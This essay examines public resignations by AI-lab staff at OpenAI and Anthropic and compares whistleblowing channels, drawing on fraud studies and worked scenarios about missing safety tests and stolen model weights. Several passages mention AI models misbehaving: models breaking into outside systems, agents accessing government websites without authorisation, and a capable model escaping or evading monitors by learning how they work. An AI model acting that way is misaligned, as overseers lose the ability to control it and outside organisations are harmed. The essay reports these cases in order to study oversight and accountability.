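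Both studies predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to how often the press now mentions extinction. But the press's dependence on industry sources is still relevant. The 2023 statement and "Pacing the Frontier" both drew attention partly because company leaders had signed them, and an employee without famous allies may find it harder to interest an editor.

Health research offers better evidence about where exaggeration starts. Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the studies they described and the resulting news stories. When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. This suggests that journalists often pass on what they receive, though the comparison can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration. A researcher who wants to keep a probability in the story should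 put it in the same sentence as the danger, because editors can easily cut a qualification that comes later.

Headlines matter because many people share articles without opening them. Sundar and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links and estimated that people shared about 75% of the links without clicking on them.

Some critics worry that extinction warnings distract people from present harms such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, using three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Preregistered means that they committed to their methods and predictions in advance. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, then rated their concern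 about various dangers.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. This is good evidence that individuals don't simply trade one concern for the other. It doesn't show how legislators divide their time or how newspapers fill their front pages, where one subject can more directly displace another. The participants also read only a few headlines, whereas Coxon's thread was followed by weeks of coverage.

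The 2026 polls that Lichtenberg cites show widespread discontent with the industry, but not necessarily fear of extinction. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents did not think it was good to build data centres rapidly, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Gallup and the Economist/YouGov both found at least 71% opposed to a data centre in their area. A respondent could give all these answers out of concern about electricity bills alone. The figures help explain why people were ready to listen to criticism of AI companies, but they don't measure how many believed what Coxon said.

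### Whether the warnings are marketing

Axios describes a common suspicion that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the dangers of their products to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour large companies. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, accepts that people could reasonably accuse AI companies of marketing, shifting blame and trying to capture their regulators.

The charge that warnings about AI are marketing fits some warnings better than others. A prediction that AI will soon outperform every human expert could help sell AI. It is much harder to see how Anthropic would benefit commercially from Hubinger's admission that it had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to find one. The company was preparing to sell shares at the time, and Senator Moreno later used such statements against it.

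The charge also fits executives better than employees who leave. Coxon told Axios that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation because he had left before any of his equity vested. He could still have wanted attention or political influence, but neither would make him part of Anthropic's marketing. Hubinger did still work at Anthropic but, as Newton notes, he had made a similar prediction in a 2022 talk, before the company released its Claude models. He is therefore very unlikely to have invented the fear to help sell shares.

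Companies' conduct is another test of whether executives believe their own warnings, because those who do should be willing to make some sacrifice. In *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*, Shultz (2026) doubted that they were, and paddo complained that Amodei had given up nothing by agreeing with Coxon. This criticism doesn't fit the whole industry, because OpenAI paused some training in the summer and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later in September. Even executives who keep building could sincerely believe that a less careful rival would take their place if they stopped, as Coxon thought people at Anthropic did.

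Lambert raised a harder objection, that the insiders are sincere but mistaken. He believed Coxon had good intentions, but thought that people at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, lived in an environment that distorted their judgement. He considered complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but took AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks seriously. Evidence that a researcher gave up money doesn't show that the researcher is right, because people also make sacrifices for false beliefs.

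Axios drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Its reporters had spoken with dozens of insiders over several months and thought it reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models. Axios also called the warnings "impossible to validate". Insiders can partly fix that by describing what alarmed them in an unreleased model. The Hugging Face break-in persuaded many people who had ignored predictions of extinction. They didn't have to trust OpenAI's motives to believe it, because Hugging Face had detected the attack itself and had no reason to advertise OpenAI's models.

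## Resigning with a public statement

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives their complaints more time to work. When a researcher leaves, managers can see that something is wrong but not what, since the researcher might have left for more money. A complaint contains more information, but managers can ignore it more easily if they are sure the person will never leave.

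A researcher who resigns publicly can explain what is wrong, and giving up the job shows that they mean it. But after resigning, they can no longer threaten to quit, and the threat can be more powerful than the resignation. OpenAI's staff helped to bring back Sam Altman in 2023 by threatening to quit, and hardly any of them had to leave.

Hirschman also explained why someone might keep complaining after they leave. A driver who replaces a bad car is rid of it, but an AI researcher who resigns is still affected by whatever the company builds, so leaving quietly would do little to protect them.

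### What a person gains and gives up

Miles Brundage described this trade-off when he left OpenAI in October 2024. He had advised its executives and board on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. He thought a company could reasonably limit some publishing, but the limits at OpenAI had become too much for him. He also found it hard to be impartial about people he worked with every day, and noted that outsiders often dismiss urgent warnings from the industry as hype.

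In return, Brundage accepted losing access to some information about the most advanced systems. He thought the public evidence was enough to justify urgency, which is a reasonable view for someone who works on policy. The loss is more serious for someone whose warning depends on unreleased models, because what they know may be out of date within months. Leaving also doesn't cancel a confidentiality agreement, so former employees can speak more freely about their opinions than about what they saw.

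People who resign also give up income and some legal protection. SB 53 refers only to employees, so someone who plans both to report a danger to California's attorney general and to resign is safer making the report first. Someone who resigns will also usually find it harder to sue for retaliation than someone the company fired.

### The case for staying

Brundage left OpenAI but still thought that in many or most cases people should work there, especially on safety and security, because regulation leaves so many decisions to employees. Those who resign can no longer ask for another test or object to a release date from inside the company.

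A related objection to resigning is that it leaves less cautious people in charge. Hirschman noticed that those who care most about quality often leave first, so the organisation loses the people who would have complained most effectively. This may have happened at OpenAI in 2024. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led its research on controlling AI much smarter than people, resigned in May. Fortune (August 2024) named eight colleagues who left after them, and Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had gone. Not all of them left in protest. John Schulman, a co-founder and one of the eight, said a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving.

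How much this objection matters depends on the person's job and how good their replacement is. A company that loses a safety researcher loses some of its ability to find problems, while losing a pretraining researcher makes it less able to build stronger models, which someone worried about those models might welcome. Both effects are small if the replacement is nearly as good. The objection is therefore strongest for safety staff who are hard to replace, and weak for people who mainly work on making models more capable.

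People who leave can also push for caution at another company. Leike and Schulman both joined Anthropic, whose founders had quit OpenAI in 2021. In its 2026 safety index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI a C. But both companies got a D+ for existential safety, and Anthropic's founders created another strong competitor in the AI race, so it is hard to say whether their exit made the world safer.

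People can also stay too long. Hirschman wrote that if an organisation does serious public harm, its members can become more convinced, as it gets worse, that they must stay to prevent something worse still. The argument for staying then seems strongest when they ought to leave. One precaution is for employees to decide in advance what would make them resign, such as a release over the safety lead's objection, and to tell a friend who can hold them to it.

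### Six statements compared

These six people resigned from OpenAI or Anthropic for different reasons, and some of their statements would have been much easier to act on than others.

| Who and when | What they alleged | What they based it on | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had come second to "shiny products" | His team had struggled to get computing power | More work on safety and security, and a change of culture |
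| Miles Brundage, OpenAI, October 2024 | Neither the developers nor the world were ready for AGI | His work advising executives and the board | Faster government action, including money for the US testing institute |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Staff faced pressure to set aside what mattered most | His own experience, and two internal documents he could not share | No specific change at the company |
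| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising would push OpenAI to override its own rules | Facebook's history and press reports about OpenAI | Three other ways to pay for ChatGPT or govern its data |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Both companies were racing towards superintelligence | Three years of research inside them | Coordinated limits on development |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | OpenAI was not careful enough | His work on its safety team, and its models' behaviour in tests | Safeguards like those at nuclear plants |

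Leike came closest to alleging a broken promise. In 2023 OpenAI had publicly pledged his Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. He wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power, and sources later told Fortune that it had never received the promised share. He had also argued with the company's leaders for some time before going public. He ended by telling OpenAI's staff that he was counting on them to change the company's culture (Fortune, May 2024).

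Brundage did not accuse anyone of misconduct. He thought OpenAI's leaders would agree that the company was not ready, and said that whether it was on track to be ready in time was a separate question. He had already told executives and the board about the gaps he saw, so nothing in his statement should have surprised them.

Sharma posted his letter on 9 February 2026. According to Particle's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Mrinank Sharma Resigns After Public ‘World In Peril’ Warning*, he listed his work on defences against AI-assisted biological threats and on an early safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. His work showed he was well placed to notice problems, but readers could not tell whether the pressure he described had weakened any particular safeguard. His confidentiality agreements may have prevented him from saying.

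Hitzig left OpenAI the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). In her New York Times essay, which DT Next republished, she accepted that OpenAI's first advertisements would probably follow its principles but feared that later ones would not. Readers can test her prediction by comparing the company's future rules with its original ones.

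Hitzig also made the most detailed proposals, so even a manager who disagreed with her about the danger would have known what she wanted. She suggested that OpenAI could charge businesses extra to subsidise other users, or give an independent board binding authority over how advertisers use people's conversations. It could also put users' data under the control of a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in users' interests. She gave the example of MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members decide whether to share their health data with researchers.

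### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon was in much the same position as the pretraining researcher in the earlier example. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic. Amrith Ramkumar, the Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed him, said in a PBS discussion on Minnesota's TPT that Coxon had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety.

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026, after four months at Anthropic. He told Axios that staff have to stay for six months before any equity vests, so he left two months too early to receive any. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). Coxon still had equity in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI too, so he was hardly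 protecting that investment.

In his thread, Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected any rival to be less responsible.

Coxon was milder about Anthropic in interviews. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that pressure to race would eventually lead it to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) cites a WIRED interview in which Coxon called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" of the two and said he did not believe it was currently cutting corners. He also did not think today's AI threatened civilisation.

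Calling a company irresponsible is consistent with saying that it isn't cutting corners if joining the race is itself irresponsible, however careful the company is. The Next Web attributes a similar view to Coxon, that private companies should not decide by themselves to develop such capabilities. He was therefore warning of a general danger, and his thread disclosed no specific misconduct for a regulator to investigate.

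The thread is also easy to defend as proportionate because it revealed no trade secrets or dangerous technical details. Exhausting internal channels first also matters less here, since Coxon had little to tell Anthropic's leaders that they did not already know. The weakness is that he gave outsiders nothing they could check about how Anthropic worked, and four months was a short time to learn about it.

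Colleagues still at Anthropic supported part of what Coxon wrote, which probably helped the thread reach its huge audience. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, agreed that people there believed AI could kill everyone. Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were generally more worried. Marks added that developers could push models towards better behaviour but could not make them reliably safe. The plan, as far as there was one, was to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models.

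Hubinger and Marks were well placed to know what people at Anthropic believed, so their agreement is good evidence for that part of Coxon's account, but they did not endorse all of it. Hubinger said Anthropic was "trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's claim that the company was acting irresponsibly.

Anthropic issued no statement at first. According to Gonzales, it then told WIRED that it had always acknowledged both the benefits and the dangers of AI, and pointed to its research on how models reach their decisions. The company has also argued for legally enforceable ways for developers to coordinate, which is close to what Coxon wanted. He suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic start by agreeing on limits to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors, and that international agreements might follow. Coxon and Anthropic therefore disagreed mainly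 about whether it was acceptable to keep building in the meantime.

### David Robinson's argument from safety work

David Robinson had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, so he knew firsthand how the company prepared its safety reports. In October 2026, he explained in The Atlantic why he had left. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that his former colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that OpenAI was "failing to achieve the level of care" he thought necessary as it sprinted between launches.

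Robinson argued that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he thought this could not continue because trial and error makes failures inevitable, and they become more serious as AI becomes more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and several layers of backup so that one human mistake can't cause a disaster.

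Robinson's claim is more useful to a board than Coxon's warning, because directors could act on it without deciding how likely extinction is. They could ask how long staff had to review each model before its release, and what would have stopped an escaping model if the first barrier had failed. Robinson's experience is also directly relevant to his claim. Coxon knew a great deal about training models, but his warning depended mostly on how companies would behave under future pressure.

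The comparison with nuclear power is limited because engineers understand fairly well how a reactor can fail, and a reactor does not look for ways around its safety systems. A capable model might get past several safeguards in the same way, for example by learning how its monitors work, so extra layers might protect people less than they would at a power plant. But this is mainly a reason to test whether the layers fail independently, and Robinson's case for more care would still hold.

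OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That assurance depends on OpenAI's own judgement of what it can manage, which Robinson had questioned.

### What changed at the companies

When Leike left, OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team and moved its work into other research groups. Eleven days after his thread, the company announced the Safety and Security Committee. Leike may have contributed to that decision, but OpenAI was also dealing with the scandal over its exit agreements. The committee was only advisory at first, so it was far from the change Leike had asked for.

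OpenAI broke up Brundage's team too, moving its economic researchers under the chief economist and spreading the rest among other groups. Some projects went to a new Mission Alignment team, which the company eliminated after 16 months, according to Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026). Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher at OpenAI, resigned soon after Brundage and told colleagues she could not see a place to continue that kind of work at the company.

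A leader who resigns may therefore leave no team inside the company to continue their work. This is uncertain because OpenAI might have broken up these teams anyway, and a leader may resign partly because support for the team is already fading. Anyone who runs a safety team should still try to settle who will take over its projects before announcing their departure, as Brundage did with some of his.

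There is little sign that the February 2026 resignations changed either company. The Next Web reported that Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in its safety framework that month. OpenAI has not publicly adopted any of Hitzig's three proposals.

Coxon has a better claim to have influenced executives. He probably affected when they spoke and how strongly, but he didn't give them the idea of slowing down. On 12 September, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) noted that this came only a few days after the resignation, but Amodei had already signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July. Two days before Coxon's thread, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also written that he favoured voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules that might require it.

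Some other events could be mistaken for responses to these public statements. Anthropic published its detailed assessment of break-ins by its own models the day after Coxon's thread, but it had begun that work well before he resigned. OpenAI paused training later that month after discovering that agents had accessed government websites. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra several days before Robinson's essay appeared.

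The strongest case for leaving may be the work some people did afterwards. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, publicly explained his departure in January 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported on his concerns about the race to AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* gives much of the credit for "Pacing the Frontier" to Guidelight AI Standards, a group that includes Adler, and to Encode AI. Brundage later founded a non-profit that promotes independent audits of frontier developers, which the leading companies have since agreed to accept. Many others had asked for audits, and neither man could have achieved these things alone, but both spent much longer on this work than on a resignation statement. A person deciding whether to leave should therefore think about what they would do in the following year.

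### Colleagues who shared the fear and stayed

Like Coxon, Hubinger feared extinction, but stayed at Anthropic. So the decision to leave doesn't seem to depend mainly on how likely a person thinks a catastrophe is. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI. Many people in the field therefore keep working despite serious fears.

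Their jobs better explain why Coxon resigned and Marks stayed. Marks also wants AI development to slow down, and signed "Pacing the Frontier", but works on safety research at Anthropic in the hope of making extinction less likely. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable. Both decisions could be right if Marks's research reduces the danger and Coxon's added to it. That depends on whether safety research at a frontier developer does more to prevent a disaster than to help the company build stronger models sooner, and researchers disagree about this.

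People who stay also have a personal interest in believing they should. They keep their salary, equity and friends at work, so Brundage's point about bias applies to them too. Their reasons may still be sound, but they should look for evidence that their presence has changed something, such as a release the company delayed because of their results. Tech Brew (2026) mentioned an Anthropic researcher who told The New Yorker he often wondered whether "maybe we should just stop". A researcher with that doubt could ask managers what test result would make them stop, and treat a refusal to answer as a reason to reconsider staying.

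A warning from a current employee can also be more striking than a resignation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found the replies from Hubinger and other current staff more shocking than Coxon's departure. Current employees can't be dismissed as bitter former ones, and they may still see new evidence and talk to decision-makers.

But employees can only do this if their company tolerates it. Amodei largely agreed with Coxon, so Hubinger and Marks said little that their chief executive would deny, and there is no public sign that Anthropic punished them. A junior employee who named a particular model or a manager's decision would take a much greater risk. The October dismissals at OpenAI, whatever the reason, would make many people there hesitate.

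Coxon's resignation prompted both Hubinger and Marks to write in response, and their support made his warning harder to dismiss. Someone who plans to resign over a general danger could try to arrange such support beforehand by asking trusted colleagues which parts of the statement they would confirm in public. If none of them recognises the company as the statement describes it, the statement may need correcting before publication.

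## Choosing a channel and the order of steps

Most evidence about which channels work comes from studies of fraud. It gives some support to starting inside the company and then going to a regulator, but it is a poor guide to how long someone should wait if they fear a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

### Evidence from other industries

Employees expose a large share of corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, using about 800 news articles per case to find who first exposed each fraud. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's leadership. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group, while journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each and the SEC 7%. Journalists' share rose to 24% when the study gave more weight to frauds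 with larger fines and settlements.

Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said that the company had responded by firing them, pushing them out or significantly changing their duties. That is probably only about 14 people, because the study had 27 employee cases and many of the employees hid their identity. The study also leaves out frauds that companies caught early and fixed quietly, so it can't show how often an internal report is enough.

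Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American public companies, though they could not read the text of the reports. Companies that received more reports went on to have fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. In an earlier version, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, Stubben and Welch (2018) found that when a company's use of its internal reporting system was higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how much companies typically differ), it had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

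This doesn't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, and the earlier version found that companies with weaker governance used their systems less. More than half of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment, and only 8.1% concerned workplace safety. A compliance office that handles personnel cases well might still struggle with a dispute over a biological weapons test.

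Reporting outside the organisation seems to bring both more change and more retaliation. Dworkin and Baucus (1998), in *Internal vs. External Whistleblowers*, compared 33 people whose employers had wrongfully fired them for reporting wrongdoing. Those who had reported externally were more effective at changing their organisation's practices but suffered more extensive retaliation. They also had stronger evidence, which may explain part of their success. Since everyone in the sample had lost their job, the comparison can't show whether an external report makes dismissal more likely.

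In *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, 91% of 102 retaliation cases involved people who had reported only inside their company. That may be because most reports are made internally. Among callers to a British whistleblowing advice line, about four in five attempts to raise a concern had been within the caller's own organisation.

The callers' experience also suggests that an unsuccessful internal report can make a later one to a regulator more effective. Among 868 callers who had raised a concern, the most common result was that nobody did anything. But the share who thought they had triggered a serious investigation rose from 16% at the first attempt to 25% at the second, and regulators seemed less likely to ignore people who had already tried somebody else. These figures probably understate how often first attempts succeed, because people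 whose first report worked had little reason to call.

Beri and Baker found a similar shift to external reporting in their 30 case studies. Half of the whistleblowers reported externally first, and at least 83% eventually did so. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Speaking up harmed the careers of roughly half and helped those of at least 17%. Beri and Baker chose their cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers, so the sample leaves out people who were ignored.

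The evidence from AI has the same weakness. AIWI has published six case studies of named AI and technology whistleblowers, most of whom reported internally first, and concludes that all six affected their companies. But it counts greater public scrutiny as an effect and did not ask the companies for their side, so its conclusion does not amount to a 100% success rate.

### What differs when the harm lies ahead

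An investigator can check an alleged fraud against a company's records, but can't check a forecast of catastrophe that way. Someone reporting such a forecast therefore depends much more on finding a recipient who understands the test results behind it.

Slow channels also work better against fraud than against the risk of a mass-casualty attack. In Beri and Baker's sample, 80% of the wrongdoing was ongoing, and it typically lasted about three years. A whistleblower who spent several months on internal reports could still stop most of it. Shareholders can also recover some of their money after a fraud comes to light, but exposing the cause of an attack would not reverse the deaths.

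Success is also harder to recognise. If a company adds a safeguard after a warning and nothing bad happens, outsiders can't tell whether the warning prevented a disaster or was mistaken. Researchers would have trouble telling these cases apart even in a large future study of AI warnings.

Financial rewards for reporting fraud don't carry over well to warnings about AI risk. Under the US False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where such rewards are often available, compared with 14% elsewhere. People who sued under the act lost about 8.6% of their annual income in the long run, or $6,500 a year, but could expect about $140,000 for coming forward. The government would recover no money from a warning about a lawful but dangerous model, so there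 would be nothing to share with the person who gave it.

Nuclear safety is a closer comparison, because workers at a power plant can report a hazard before anyone gets hurt. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission received between 170 and 270 allegations a year from 2020 to 2024, according to its *Allegation Program 2024 Annual Trends Report*. An AI regulator that received a few hundred reports a year, instead of the SEC's tens of thousands, could have a specialist read each one. However, no AI regulator yet has technical standards as detailed as those nuclear inspectors can enforce.

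### Comparing the channels

The table compares the channels for an employee of a large developer in California. The entries are rough judgements, and a particular company or agency could do much better or worse.

| Channel | Speed | Power to stop harm | AI expertise | Confidentiality | Legal protection | Reversibility | Risk of distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager or safety lead | Hours to days | Can restore a test; may be able to delay a release | High | Recipient knows the name | Good for violations, narrower for danger alone | High | Low, though managers may soften it |
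| Company hotline | Weeks | Only by referral | Depends on whom compliance staff consult | Anonymous, but details may identify the writer | Similar to a manager | High | Low |
| Board or safety committee | Days to weeks | High | Varies; relies on briefings | Directors may tell executives | Probably good for directors, unclear for trustees | Moderate | Low |
| Regulator or attorney general | Weeks to months | High if the company broke a law | Limited but growing | Partial; better at the SEC | Strongest | Low once an investigation starts | Moderate; may shrink to a legal question |
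| AI safety institute | No promised time | Can only advise | High | No published procedure | Unclear | Moderate | Low |
| Legislature | Days for a letter, years for a law | Low at first | Usually low | Usually no legal duty | Limited | Low after public testimony | High |
| Press or public | Days to weeks | Indirect | Varies | Reporter can withhold a name, but the company can search | Almost none in the United States | None | High |

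Nearly all the people who could stop a release within days work for the company or sit on its board. This is the main practical reason to raise a warning internally first when a release is close, even for an employee who expects a cold reception.

### A required test dropped ten days before release

Suppose that on 1 May an engineer at a large Californian AI developer learns that managers have dropped a test of whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company's safety framework requires this test on the final version of each model. The release is on 11 May. The test takes four days and staff need another day to study the results, so the test has to start by 6 May.

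The engineer should write that same day to the safety lead, or to someone else who can put the test back on the schedule. The message only needs to give the framework's requirement and the schedule, and ask for the test to start by 6 May or the release to be postponed. Prompts and model outputs are unnecessary because the complaint is that there is no test result. The engineer should ask for an answer by the evening of 2 May and look for a lawyer in the meantime. Kodama and Chen suggest consulting a lawyer before using internal or external channels, and note that many offer free consultations, but the engineer shouldn't delay a simple question about a missing test to do so.

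If the safety lead refuses or does not reply, the engineer should write on 3 May to the executive who approves the release and to an independent director or safety committee member. That would leave three days to get the test started. The anonymous hotline would create a useful record, but the first monthly update might arrive after the release. If nobody has acted by 6 May, the engineer can only ask for the release to be postponed, and should contact California's attorney general.

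SB 53 may not protect that report. It protects a covered employee who reports that a developer "has violated" the law, and if the framework requires the test only before release, the company may not have violated anything until 11 May. The engineer could instead report a catastrophic danger, but the company skipped the test that might have shown it. A lawyer should therefore check whether the framework set an earlier deadline that the company has already missed.

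If another team had run an equivalent test and the framework allowed it as a substitute, the engineer could instead ask the company to document the substitution and stop there. If the company planned to publish the model's weights, which it could not recall afterwards, the engineer should contact the board and the attorney general together on 3 May. The engineer should do the same if a manager ordered the test to be recorded as complete, because the engineer would then have evidence of a deliberate falsehood.

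If the model will run only on the company's own computers, advisers could reasonably disagree about waiting until 6 May to contact the attorney general. Some would do it earlier because the office needs every available day. Others would worry that an outside report would make executives defensive just as the board was about to restore the test. Waiting seems slightly better, because the attorney general is unlikely to stop a release within a week and the company can withdraw a hosted model later.

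They might also disagree about how much testing is enough. According to Kodama and Chen, the EU's code of practice recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before a release. A director who knew this might prefer to delay the release properly rather than rush the testing.

Few advisers would suggest going to the press before 11 May. After that date, an outside watchdog might notice that a document was missing, but would be much less likely to notice that a report left out a test. The Midas Project, for example, pointed out that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the developer's safety report did not mention the biological test, the engineer might be the only person willing to tell the attorney general about the omission.

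### A false public account of a security incident

A publicly traded developer announces that intruders reached a test server but took no model files. One of its security analysts has logs showing that the intruders copied the weights of an unreleased model. The analyst also has a message in which the chief executive and the head of security discussed those logs the day before the announcement.

The analyst should see a lawyer, then report to the SEC and the board's audit committee on the same day. The executives who would normally correct the statement already knew it was false. Asking them to look again would mainly warn them that somebody had noticed, and they could easily delete messages.

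The report to the SEC should go in before the internal one, even if only by an hour. The Dodd-Frank Act does not protect people who report only internally (Andreadakis and Kafteranis, *Internal Whistleblowing in the US after Digital Realty Trust v Somers*, 2025). Sarbanes-Oxley should protect the internal report at a public company, but there is little reason to give up the additional protection of Dodd-Frank.

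Both recipients need the announcement, the relevant part of the logs and the executives' message. They don't need the weights, customers' data or a working description of the flaw that let the intruders in. The analyst can say where the full logs are and ask the audit committee to preserve them.

The committee could order a correction within days, so two weeks is a generous deadline. The SEC will take much longer and may say nothing while it investigates. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (March 2026) noted that the SEC and the Justice Department had reduced enforcement and that whistleblower awards were lower, although regulators still prioritized conduct involving AI. The analyst should therefore not rely on the SEC alone.

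The EU AI Office is a good second regulator to approach if the company has signed the code of practice, because signatories must report the theft of model weights within five days. California's rules are less helpful because they require companies to report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury, though the attorney general could still investigate a false statement about catastrophic risk.

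The fact most likely to change this route is whether the executives had seen the logs when they made the announcement. If they had not, the announcement might have been an honest mistake, and the analyst should show the logs to the head of security and allow two or three days for a correction. If the company refuses to correct it, the analyst should return to the original route.

The hardest disagreement would be over whether to tell the public. A lawyer might advise the analyst to say nothing more while the SEC works. A security expert might reply that whoever has the weights could already be using them to attack hospitals or banks, which can't prepare for a threat they don't know about. Reporting to the FBI might address both concerns, since the FBI could warn likely targets without a public announcement. SB 53 would protect a covered employee's report to the FBI, as a federal authority,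 if the theft posed a catastrophic danger.

Going to a journalist makes sense only if the company refuses to correct its statement, the authorities have had a fair chance to act, and people remain in danger. Showing that the weights were stolen and that executives knew would then be enough. If the flaw is still open, the journalist should leave out anything that would help someone else exploit it.

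### A lawful race that may be catastrophic

The pretraining researcher from the earlier example has no missing test or false statement to report. Suppose the company's next large training run begins in three months.

The researcher should start with the head of research or the chief executive, whichever decides on training runs. In a short memo, the researcher could predict what the next model will be able to do, explain which safeguards will probably fail, and ask the company to commit in writing to stop if tests produce specified results. The memo can include confidential results because its recipient already has access to them.

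A month is long enough to get an answer. If the answer is no, the researcher should send the memo to the board and ask for a decision before the run begins. If the directors also say no, the researcher has exhausted the internal channels.

The researcher would next take the warning to lawmakers and the public, because regulators mostly enforce existing rules and the researcher wants a new one. Legal protection is weakest at this step. No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers from retaliation by default, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, although many statutes cover particular industries and subjects. California's general whistleblower law does not protect the researcher either, because the company has broken no law. The researcher should use public evidence and personal opinion, and have a lawyer check the employment contract for a non-disparagement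 clause.

A single discovery could give the researcher a much better channel. Suppose the company tells investors that its models are years away from automating AI research, while an internal forecast puts it at eight months. The researcher would then have evidence of a possibly misleading statement and could take it to the SEC, much as the security analyst did. A test result showing a specific catastrophic danger could justify a report to the attorney general, although SB 53 might not cover the researcher's job.

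Without such a discovery, advisers would probably disagree more about this case than about either of the others. Some would tell the researcher to resign before the training run, and others would say to stay and keep access to results and colleagues. Since the job is to make models more capable, resigning or moving to safety work seems easier to defend than continuing as before.

They would also disagree about whether to publish the internal forecast if it did not contradict anything the company had said. The public arguably has a right to know how soon such a change may come, but the forecast might be wrong, and publishing it could encourage rivals to move faster. If the chief executive already gives similar dates in interviews, the document adds too little to what the public already knows to justify the legal risk.

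### Using several channels together

Telling a regulator and the board at the same time works best when the complaint is about something the company's leaders have already done. The directors can correct a false statement quickly, while the regulator can make sure they don't bury the evidence. It works less well when the company could solve the problem in a day. Once executives know a regulator is involved, they may route every conversation through lawyers, and an engineer who only wanted to rerun a test could have to wait longer.

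The employee also has to decide whether to tell the board about the report to the regulator. Telling the board discourages directors from ignoring the warning. It can also help in a later retaliation case by showing that the company knew about the report. But it gives up some confidentiality, and reporting anonymously to the regulator may offer little protection if the employee has just sent the board a signed memo on the same subject.

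After a regulator has received a complaint, a legislator can add pressure by having staff ask the agency whether it has opened an inquiry. The staff don't need to see the confidential evidence to ask. A journalist may also be able to report that a complaint exists, but the employee should first ask the regulator's staff whether publicity would damage the investigation.

Reporting with colleagues is often better than reporting alone. Several people can correct each other's mistakes, and the company will find it harder to portray them all as disgruntled. But each additional person may tell somebody else. A researcher can reduce this risk by first asking colleagues about the evidence, without mentioning a plan to report it.

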